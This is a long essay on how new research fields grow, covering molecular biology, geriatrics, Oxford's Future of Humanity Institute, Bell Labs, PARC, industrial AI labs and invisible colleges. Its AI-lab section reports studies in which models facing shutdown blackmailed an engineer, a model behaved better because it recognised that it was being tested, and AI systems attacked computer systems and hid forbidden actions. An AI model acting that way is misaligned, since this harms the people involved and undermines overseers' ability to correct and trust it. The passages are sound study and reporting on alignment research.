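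Eighteen scientists won Nobel Prizes between 1954 and 1965 for work on the molecular biology of the gene. The foundation had supported 15 of them, on average about 19 years before the prize. This is impressive, but the foundation was one of the largest private funders of science when governments spent little on it, so it could hardly have avoided supporting many of the best people in the field. The count also leaves out any grants that led nowhere. The long delay is more informative because it shows that an early review would have missed most of the eventual success, as with quantum computing.

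Historians disagree about how much the foundation caused. Robert Kohler's histories present Weaver as a capable manager who worked closely with the scientists he funded. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the programme mainly moved instruments from physics into biology and overlooked people with more original ideas. For example, the foundation declined to fund a Cambridge institute where Joseph Needham and his colleagues planned to study how embryos take shape. Robert Olby and others defended Weaver in 1984, citing examples such as Astbury and Pauling. Kay thinks the foundation had great influence but steered biology towards proteins and towards its own interest in controlling human behaviour.

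Pauling's change of subject is good evidence that Weaver altered the direction of research. But molecular biology might not have appeared much later without him, since physicists and chemists were already becoming interested in living things. Universities made the field less dependent on its first donor. After the Second World War the American government took over most of the funding, and the laboratories Weaver had supported were well placed to compete for it.

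### Geriatrics and the limits of academic posts

The John A. Hartford Foundation, a New York charity, tried more deliberately to build a field inside universities. In 1982 it decided to concentrate on geriatrics, the medical care of older people, because the population was ageing and few doctors were trained in it. Norman Volk, a former chair of its board, described the strategy in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Norman Volk, April 1, 2016* (2016), an interview for a study of how to grow small scientific fields. The foundation could not match the budget of the National Institutes of Health, so it paid leading schools to train teachers, who would then train others in their regions.

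Geriatrics in the US gained a qualification, a training route and money for teachers at about the same time. In 1987 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended centres of excellence to train academic leaders in the subject. The John A. Hartford Foundation funded the first of them in 1988. That year, the professional boards for family doctors and specialists in internal medicine created a certificate in geriatrics that required a two-year fellowship, and the US accreditor of medical training approved 78 fellowship programmes.

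By 2008 the John A. Hartford Foundation had committed more than $45 million over 11 years to 28 institutions for the medical centres. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Putting Geriatric Medicine on the Map* reports a further $39 million for the Beeson awards, which gave promising researchers $150,000 a year for three years. The foundation ran similar programmes in nursing and social work. The Council on Social Work Education (2013) counted 31 grants worth $65 million for social work alone.

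The foundation also worked to win support within universities. It looked for nursing schools that could obtain matching funds from their universities, so that the universities had a stake in the work. Its trustees sometimes joined staff on visits because deans and university presidents were then more likely to attend. It worked with licensing bodies to add questions about older patients to their examinations, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject even without a grant. Volk recalled that when a grant ran into serious trouble, the cause was often a problem at the institution, such as a dean leaving and not being replaced. About nine in ten of these grants later recovered.

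The John A. Hartford Foundation's *Centers of Excellence in Geriatric Medicine and Training* reports that 82 per cent of the faculty the centres supported were still in academic geriatrics. The foundation's *Celebrating Thirty Years of Aging* adds that the centres trained 68 per cent of all geriatrics fellows in the United States. Neither figure comes with a comparison group, and selection effects are likely because the foundation had chosen schools that were already strong in geriatrics.

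Recruitment was much less successful. In 2012, 24 years after the first centres opened, Mount Sinai, a New York hospital and medical school, reported that the United States had fewer than 900 full-time academic geriatricians. Some experts thought it needed 2,400. Volk estimated in 2016 that the country had fewer than 7,000 geriatric specialists of all kinds and needed about 20,000. Geriatricians had to train for longer than general physicians, and then earned less than doctors in many other specialties. To attract more people, the boards had cut the required fellowship from two years to one in 1998, but this did not raise pay. Most young doctors still chose other work, even though universities had given geriatrics nearly everything that a field needs according to the case for universities.

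By 2013 the Hartford Foundation had shifted from building academic capacity to applying existing expertise in hospitals and other places that care for older people. Volk also suggested that geriatricians train doctors in other specialties, such as cardiology. This would spread the field's knowledge without thousands more people having to join it, which suggests that the number of specialists is too narrow a measure of what the foundation achieved.

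Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, shows how much easier recruitment is when a new subject helps people's careers. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes its spread through American law schools, drawing on a history by Steven Teles. Early scholars could publish quickly because so few people had applied basic economics to the law. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he got tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. In the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began paying for programmes at leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools did not want to be left out, and eight more started programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the subject in the second half of the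 decade, far less than geriatrics cost. Muehlhauser warns that he studied this case only briefly. He also chose his cases partly because good sources existed, which favours fields that had a noticeable influence.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is the clearest case against relying on a university. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including what might cause its extinction. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI's first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of this funded a few people for three years. Bostrom told Ough that he looked for people willing to work where there was "not yet a very clear methodology or a clear paradigm".

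The fullest history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), is by one of the institute's first researchers, who warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough is more critical, but his article appeared in a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that was also FHI's largest funder. Oxford has said very little in public, so most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from former staff.

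At first the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and had to produce work that academics and funders would recognise. Its first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of using technology to enhance human abilities. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on risk in the insurance industry. These projects gave staff some time for the questions they cared about most. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books, though Sandberg concedes that much of this may have done more to satisfy the grants than to advance the institute's mission.

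In 2009 Bostrom began a book about risks to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. Published in 2014, it became a bestseller and introduced many readers to the risks of advanced AI. By then FHI had hired two technical researchers on AI safety. Because many AI researchers doubted that the subject contained any real science, FHI's staff began publishing at mainstream AI conferences. They also surveyed AI researchers about when machines would match human abilities, as others have done since. In 2017 Allan Dafoe started a programme at FHI on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that might control how people develop and use AI. He published its research agenda in 2018.

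Many of FHI's results were concepts rather than findings. One is the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous information. Each person may misjudge the consequences, and the step goes ahead if just one of them is too optimistic, so the risk rises with the number of people who could act. Outsiders have found ideas like this useful, but concepts are harder to test than experimental results. It is easier to show that the institute influenced public debate than that its forecasts were true.

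FHI also trained researchers. In 2018 it launched a two-year Research Scholars Programme and began funding Oxford doctoral students from subjects as different as law, computer science and zoology. Jan Leike spent time at the institute before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that companies use to train language models on people's judgements. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Owain Evans and two research scholars helped to create a test of whether language models give truthful answers, which AI companies still use. FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them, because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. Like Rockefeller, it supplied people to the wider field even though it kept few of them. It is not known how much of its alumni's later success came from FHI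 choosing people who would have done well anyway.

### How FHI lost its place at Oxford

The success of *Superintelligence* made FHI much richer. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second donation was the largest in the philosophy faculty's history at the time. At its peak the institute had around 40 staff, many more of them non-philosophers than philosophers, and was larger than the faculty that housed it.

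FHI wanted to hire quickly and work with companies and charities, while the faculty had to follow Oxford's rules on pay, recruitment and grants. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person from outside philosophy. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, the institute's administrators had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it. The governance team, which had become FHI's largest group, left the university in 2021 to escape these restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

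In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. It allowed occasional exceptions, but senior researchers and many junior ones left, and by June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Jan Kulveit, who had led an FHI project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world and had been offered a grant. The university found the grant too difficult to accept because it would have paid for outside software engineers, so the expansion never took place.

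The faculty's side is harder to reconstruct. Its chair from 2018, Chris Timpson, declined to comment to Ough. In a short reply to detailed questions, Oxford said that it regularly reviews its research structures and had decided to close the institute, and it recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field". People who dealt with FHI described it as careless about rules. Staff used their own email service and travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once paid monthly charges for a visitor's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The faculty was small and mainly taught and researched philosophy, so it also had reason to worry about administering a much larger organisation with different aims.

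In FHI's own account, Sandberg puts some of the blame on the institute. He writes that it put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom as a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought this set the institute back by about a year. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the university took this badly.

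In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about black people's intelligence, and apologised for it. Oxford suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues, which left FHI without a working director. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and denied that the closure was connected with the email.

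Senior staff had considered moving to one of Oxford's colleges or to the physics department, or leaving the university. They were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, and none of the plans worked out. Bostrom later said he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly broad questions in the same faculty, outlasted FHI. Ough describes it as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand. Its survival at the time suggests the faculty could tolerate research on humanity's future, and that FHI's size and conduct contributed to FHI's closure. But an institute that has to stay small and resemble its host may have to give up some of its more unusual questions.

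### What a university host supplies and puts at risk

FHI might never have existed without Oxford, because Martin had given his money to the university, not to Bostrom. Oxford's name helped the institute attract staff and gain credibility with governments. The university also gave it access to doctoral students from many subjects, which few independent institutes can offer. In return, the faculty controlled whom FHI could hire and whether it could accept or spend a grant. Donors could not solve that problem by giving more money, and a larger grant may have made it worse by adding to the faculty's work.

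A field is safer if it has many hosts. When a dean left one of the Hartford Foundation's 28 medical centres, the others could carry on, and Weaver's programme did not depend on any one university. FHI, however, depended on a single faculty, and experimental psychology in Germany relied on chairs that philosophers wanted back. Both needed philosophers to make room for people whose work they might not value by their own standards. A field without agreed methods is particularly vulnerable in this position because it has no settled standards of its own to offer instead.

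Molecular biology and geriatrics had an advantage here because colleagues could judge much of the work without first accepting a new field. Pauling was already a respected chemist when he turned to proteins, and geriatricians were qualified doctors. Universities may therefore be better at adopting a young subject once it has produced something an established department can recognise, which leaves open who should pay for the work before then.

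The claim that a field lasts only inside universities is too strong, at least in the short term. After FHI closed, research on AI risk kept growing in companies and independent organisations that employ many of FHI's former staff. But most of these organisations still have their first generation of leaders, and they hire many people with university degrees. An independent institute can avoid a faculty's control over its budget and appointments more easily than it can do without the universities that train its recruits.

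## The case for industrial labs

Universities can train a young field's researchers but cannot always afford what those researchers need to study. Computer science departments, for example, are not set up to pay for training a leading AI model. Training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

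People who favour industrial labs think companies offer researchers definite problems as well as money. A company's product fails in particular ways, and someone wants each failure fixed. Researchers who disagree about their field's basic questions can still agree that a telephone line is noisy or that a chatbot has lied. A company can also put mathematicians, chemists and engineers on one team without having to fit them into academic departments. In return, the company decides how long the work continues and who may read the results.

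### How Bell Labs worked

The usual model for such a laboratory is Bell Labs, which the American telephone company AT&T and its manufacturing arm set up in 1925. AT&T had a regulated monopoly over most of the country's telephones. Its local companies helped fund research by paying it a small share of their revenue, and they could generally recover the cost through customers' bills. Research that took 20 years could still be worth paying for, because AT&T expected its cables and exchanges to last for decades and owned so much of the network that it would benefit from almost any improvement.

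*The Idea Factory* (2012), Jon Gertner's history of Bell Labs, describes how closely the lab's scientists worked with its engineers. By the late 1960s Bell Labs employed about 15,000 people. Around 1,200 had doctorates, and most of the staff developed equipment rather than doing research. Mervin Kelly, who ran research there and later became president, wanted an electronic replacement for the mechanical switches that connected calls. In 1945 he approved a group of physicists, chemists and engineers to study solids. When an early design for an amplifier failed, the theorist John Bardeen worked out a possible reason and the experimentalist Walter Brattain tested it. In December 1947 the two built the first transistor.

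Bell Labs' record has the same survivorship problem as Rockefeller's, and few other companies had a monopoly's income.

### Information theory, from a company journal to the universities

Bell Labs also produced the founding paper of a new field, information theory. Claude Shannon, a mathematician who joined in 1941, spent much of the war working on secret codes and on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Two Bell engineers, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, had tried in the 1920s to measure how much information a line could carry, but neither fully accounted for noise. Shannon did in "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", which Bell's technical journal published in 1948.

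Shannon ignored what a message means and measured how uncertain the receiver is before it arrives. If a source produces symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, each symbol carries on average

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits, where one bit is the information in a single toss of a fair coin. A biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries only about 0.47 bits per toss, because the result is rarely a surprise. A record of 1,000 tosses can therefore be squeezed into roughly 470 binary digits.

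His result about noise was more surprising. Suppose a line corrupts one digit in 100. Sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the errors to about three in 10,000, but messages take three times as long. Engineers had assumed that they could make errors ever rarer only by sending ever more slowly. Shannon proved that every channel has a capacity, C, and that at any speed below C a suitable code can make errors as rare as anyone likes. For a line with bandwidth W, signal power S and random noise of power N, the capacity is

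C = W log₂(1 + S/N).

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits a second. The best dial-up modems of 1994 ran at 28,800.

Shannon's proof showed that good codes exist, but not how to build one that a machine could use. This gave the field a supply of hard puzzles with a clear test of success, which Kuhn thought a mature science needs. His colleague Richard Hamming had already found a code that adds three check digits to every four digits of a message and corrects any single error. Others spent the next 45 years trying to get close to capacity, and a French team did so in 1993.

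Universities took up the subject quickly. In 1949 the University of Illinois Press reissued the paper as a book, with an essay by Warren Weaver, the Rockefeller Foundation officer who had backed molecular biology. By 1951 Robert Fano was teaching information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In a term paper, his student David Huffman gave the most efficient way to encode symbols one at a time, and engineers still use his method to compress images and files. American radio engineers formed a professional group for the subject in 1951 and started its journal in 1953. Shannon moved to MIT in 1956.

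The field also developed standards that caught mistakes. The mathematician Joseph Doob complained in a 1949 review of Shannon's paper that it was "not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". Mathematicians in the United States and the Soviet Union supplied more rigorous proofs during the 1950s. By 1956 people were applying the theory to psychology, economics and much else, so Shannon published a short editorial, "The Bandwagon", asking them to be more careful. Outsiders found the results useful too. In 1971 a NASA spacecraft used an error-correcting code to send pictures from Mars.

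It is harder to say how much of this depended on Bell Labs. Shannon needed no expensive equipment, and he had described his interest in a general theory of communication in a 1939 letter, while still a student at MIT. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician there, was working on a related statistical theory. Bell probably contributed problems to work on, its engineers' earlier work, and the freedom to spend years on a project nobody had assigned him. It published the result openly, so others could build a field on it. Universities then trained many of the people who continued the work, which fits the case for universities.

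### How inventions left Bell and Xerox

Anyone could use Shannon's published theory, but Bell patented its inventions. In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. Under the 1956 consent decree that settled the case, Bell had to license all its existing patents without charge.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured the decree's effect by comparing later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. The decree led to a lasting increase in inventions that built on Bell's patents, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated telecommunications, so newcomers there could use its patents for free but had few potential customers. In a 2017 working paper with the same title, Watzinger and colleagues put the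 increase at 17 per cent and attributed most of it to young and small companies.

Although patents do not measure the growth of a science, the study is good evidence that Bell, despite its generous reputation, had been keeping useful knowledge from spreading. The company had licensed the transistor to other manufacturers since 1952, but many smaller firms used its patents only after the government made them free.

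Knowledge spread from Xerox in a less orderly way. In 1970 Xerox, which dominated photocopying, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California. Robert Taylor, who had managed computing research for the US Defense Department, recruited many of PARC's computer scientists from the university groups the department funded. Within a few years PARC had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and Ethernet, a way of connecting computers in the same building. It also developed the laser printer, which earned Xerox billions of dollars.

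Most of PARC's other ideas reached the public through other companies. Robert Metcalfe, one of Ethernet's inventors, left in 1979 and founded 3Com to sell it. Charles Simonyi, who had worked on PARC's word processor, moved to Microsoft in 1981, and John Warnock and Charles Geschke left in 1982 to found Adobe. Apple engineers saw PARC's software in 1979, after Apple let Xerox buy some of its shares. Xerox's own office computer, the Star, went on sale in 1981 at more than $16,000 and sold poorly. The business scholar Henry Chesbrough later studied 35 ventures that came out of Xerox's research centres and found that those that went public were eventually worth more in total than Xerox.

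PARC therefore benefited computing much more than it benefited Xerox. Its ideas spread because people could leave and take their skills with them, which was easier because most noncompete agreements are unenforceable in California. But a company has less reason to keep paying for research when its rivals profit from it.

### The decline of corporate research

*The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2019), by the economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon, Andrea Patacconi and Jungkyu Suh, documents how far American companies withdrew from research. It uses National Science Foundation figures in which basic and applied research made up about 30 per cent of business spending on research and development in 1985 and less than 20 per cent in 2015. It also cites a count of the R&D 100 awards, which a trade magazine gives each year to inventions it considers important. The 500 largest American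 companies won 41 per cent of them in 1971 and 6 per cent in 2006.

The economists gave several reasons. Rivals could use a company's discoveries, and companies that narrowed their product range had fewer uses for unexpected findings. Universities were doing more research that companies could draw on. Strict competition policy had once made it hard for large companies to get new technology by buying smaller companies, so they had to invent their own, but such purchases became easier from the 1980s.

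Supporters of industrial labs think their decline cost the United States something that universities and start-ups could not fully replace, because corporate labs had combined many disciplines on a scale large enough to turn a discovery into a working technology. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) tested part of this claim in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* by measuring how often patents cite scientific papers. Citations to novel science have fallen, and the fall is correlated with large companies' withdrawal from science, as measured by how many papers they publish. That withdrawal has been greatest in the physical sciences.

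The correlation does not show which came first. Companies may have stopped publishing because new science had become harder to use, and a patent citation is only a rough sign that an inventor relied on a paper. The decline in research spending is clearer, and it should worry anyone who wants a field to depend on companies. Bell Labs shrank after the government broke up AT&T in 1984, and in 2008 its then owner, Alcatel-Lucent, withdrew from basic physics.

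AI has gone the other way, with companies spending heavily on it, and much of the best-known alignment work now comes from them. For example, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers jointly published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. Other companies and universities have since adopted the method so widely that it passes the test of usefulness to outsiders as clearly as anything in the field.

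### Alignment work that needs a company

Anthropic's work on blackmail shows how a product's failure can become a research problem. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model about to be shut down could blackmail the engineer responsible. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this behavior occurred and how to stop it.

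They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act on its own. In those situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI.

The team first trained the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. About 10,000 examples reduced the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also explained why the AI was refusing, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this material. The team then tried conversations in which a human faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, which worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the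 team left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate was 19 per cent.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories of AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

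A comparison of two models suggests why the less direct methods are preferable. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But that score didn't reveal that, in situations unlike its training, the model misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

Few people outside Anthropic could have done this work. Kutasov and colleagues used the company's own training environments and the partly trained models from which it makes Claude, and could repeat the training many times with one ingredient changed. Anthropic then used the methods on every Claude model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. A university group might have had the same idea, but it could not have tested it this way on a leading commercial model or used it to train the next one.

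The results have limits, several of which the team points out. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, the tests cover a finite set of situations, and the methods may work differently with another company's models. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The success against blackmail is progress on a well-defined failure, but it may not extend to every situation a model will meet.

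Other useful work needs less privileged access. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how Anthropic set AI agents to work on ten alignment failures, using public benchmarks and about 30 minutes on a single processor for each training run. The agents ran on Claude, but a university could afford experiments of that size. Even within companies, some staff report having little more access to models than academics do, according to Transformer.

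Industrial labs also have the simpler advantage of higher pay. Transformer estimates that the average computer science doctoral student earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Companies can also recruit people who have just finished fellowships. High salaries help keep researchers in the field, but they can also draw away people who would otherwise have taught the next generation.

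### Who decides what gets published

Bell published Shannon's theory in full. AI companies used to be similarly open, but Transformer reports that around 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish, as they turned their research into products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being able to do research with no commercial use and suspected that this had become harder.

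A former OpenAI employee, who asked not to be named, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. The former employee said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than accuracy, and that some people avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Claims about how good AI would be were reportedly held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks. This is one person's account, reported by Transformer, whose main funder also supports non-profit groups that work on alignment.

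Google DeepMind has also tightened its publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important. The company replied that it remained committed to research and that its teams could still publish under the changes.

Selective publication can mislead even if every published paper is correct. Suppose a company runs 20 safety studies, ten reassuring and ten worrying, and publishes nine of the reassuring ones and three of the worrying ones. Readers will see three reassuring papers for every worrying one. Companies do publish some unwelcome findings, as Anthropic did with its findings on blackmail. Lindsey also mentions Claude and other AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. But readers cannot tell how many other results a company has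 withheld.

### What happened to two teams at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, led it with Jan Leike, who had spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured.

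That December the team published a study of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger student. It used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label training examples for the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, the student often performed about as well as GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. The study was a small-scale stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI, and it would have been hard to do without access to GPT-4's training.

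Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which was about ten months old. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised 20 per cent of computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and later worked on *Teaching Claude Why*. As at PARC, the company ended the programme, but at least some of the researchers stayed in the field.

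OpenAI disbanded another group, its Mission Alignment team, in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become the company's "chief futurist". According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*, OpenAI called the change routine and said the staff would do similar work elsewhere, but did not say where.

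The second closure is weaker evidence about research than the first. Platformer describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) describes the job as keeping the company's systems safe and trustworthy. If Platformer is right, the team was not mainly a research group. Spreading specialists across a company can bring them closer to the products they need to influence, but it leaves nobody with a budget and a deadline for working on problems that no current product has.

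### Two interpretability teams change course

Companies can also redirect a team without closing it. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead work on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on specific tasks.

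The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that describe a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They hoped people could interpret each feature. The researchers made the descriptions more accurate but could not say how much accuracy was enough. They learned faster when they turned to practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false.

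They modelled the new approach on Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored zero for misalignment on some of the company's tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Interpretability researchers found the pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the misalignment rate rose to about 8 per cent. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones.

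Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. It once aimed to understand neural networks fully, but now prioritises work that should improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can rely less on reading what they write. The company also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

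Critics fear that the field will lose its more ambitious work. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that asking for results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum essay, argues that work that only improves understanding will lose if interpretability has to compete with cheaper methods on immediate usefulness.

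DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders is a good reason to want clear tests, and the two teams may have drawn the same lesson from similar evidence. But they also work under similar pressures, and few other groups have comparable access to leading models. Information theorists took 45 years to produce practical codes close to Shannon's limit. If full reverse-engineering is possible but takes that long, teams working to an 18-month horizon will not find out. Nanda and colleagues do not think such work should stop, but universities and independent institutes may now have to do more of it, with less access to leading models.

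### Where the comparison with Bell Labs fails

The most important difference is that frontier AI companies build the technology whose dangers their alignment researchers study. AT&T wanted to know exactly how noisy its lines were because every improvement saved it money, and nothing Shannon found could have forced it to stop selling telephone calls. An alignment researcher may find that a model is too dangerous to release, or that the company should not train the next one, and the research then conflicts with the business that pays for it.

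This conflict affects some alignment work more than the rest. Customers dislike models that lie or ignore instructions, so companies have good commercial reasons to fix those faults. They have less reason to fund work on failures that would appear only in much more capable systems, the work the Superalignment team was created to do.

Competition makes the conflict worse. Bell's monopoly gave it time, and publishing did it little harm because no rival could take its customers. AI companies compete for users, staff and investment. Safety research can reveal how a model works, so even a company that wants others to use its alignment methods may hesitate to publish the details. Unlike Bell under the 1956 decree, these companies are under no court order to license what they know.

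Outsiders also find the results much harder to check than Shannon's proofs, which mathematicians in Moscow could test with a copy of his paper. Kutasov and colleagues call for other laboratories to replicate their findings, but the best-equipped ones belong to Anthropic's competitors, and none of them has the partly trained versions of Claude that the experiments depended on.

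## The case for networks, courses and workshops

Robert Taylor staffed PARC largely from university groups whose members already knew one another, and many of PARC's ideas later left with its staff. Some people conclude from cases like this that the type of employer matters little to a young field. They think a field grows from a small group of people who meet often, teach newcomers and agree on how to judge one another's work, even if they all have different employers. A donor who accepted this would fund courses, meetings and travel before funding a building.

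### How a loose network becomes a specialty

Sociologists of the 1960s called such groups "invisible colleges". In 1972 two American researchers, Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins, argued that small, close-knit and deliberately organised groups drive change in a science. They said such a group needs an intellectual leader, whose ideas give it a direction, and an organiser, who finds money, posts and places to meet. One person can do both jobs. The group also needs a research programme (a shared plan of what to work on and how) and a training centre where students learn by working beside established members.

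Mullins divided the growth of a group into four stages, which Harvey (2012) describes in detail in *Social Research Glossary*. In the first, a few scientists come to see a problem in the same new way. They may never have met, they have other projects, and nobody is training students in the subject. Mullins called this the "normal" stage, a confusing name because, as Harvey points out, the stage is closer to Kuhn's pre-paradigmatic period than to his normal science.

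In the network stage, the scientists start talking regularly in twos and threes, write papers together and recruit one another. Partners change often, and the network goes no further unless a research success attracts others. A cluster forms when three or more researchers with doctorates gather with their students at one or a few institutions. By then the members know they are a group, and outsiders often have a name for them. The subject becomes a specialty when the students find posts elsewhere and train students of their own, and when institutions offer jobs in it by name. The field can then survive the end of any one friendship, but it loses some of its community spirit.

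Mullins tied the stages to four kinds of contact: serious discussion of current research, joint authorship, the training of students, and work in the same laboratory. Historians can therefore check his account against records. He thought most groups never reach the last stage and have no effect on their science.

The model has two obvious gaps. Harvey notes that Mullins did not try to explain why only some groups obtain money and posts, although the last two stages depend on both. Universities supply most of those posts, so the model describes what has to happen before a university adopts a field more than it offers an alternative to universities. The model also doesn't address whether a group's work is correct, and friends who referee one another's papers can share a mistake for years. In the glossary's entry on invisible colleges, Harvey objects that this way of studying science treats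 circulation within a group as enough to make work knowledge.

### Murray's test on the study of language

Mullins based his model on a group that succeeded. Finding an organiser in every successful group would mean little unless failed groups lacked one, so the sociologist Stephen Murray looked for both kinds of group. His *Theory Groups and the Study of Language in North America* (1994) turned Griffith and Mullins's theory into explicit conditions and compared them with the careers of leading theorists of language. Murray's cases range from scholars who worked alone to groups that dominated a discipline. He asked why groups formed around some theorists and not others.

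The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf is still famous for his idea that language shapes thought, but he earned his living as a fire-insurance inspector and had no doctoral students to continue his work when he died in 1941. By contrast, Noam Chomsky, who proposed that a system of formal rules underlies every language, worked at MIT, where his colleague Morris Halle did much to build a doctoral programme in linguistics. The programme opened in 1961, and its graduates soon held posts across the United States.

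Murray also followed two groups that began around the same time as Chomsky's. One studied how communities use speech in everyday life. The other, ethnoscience, looked at how people classify plants, illnesses or relatives to try to work out how their culture organises knowledge. Ethnoscience had able people and a clear method, but it broke up within about two decades.

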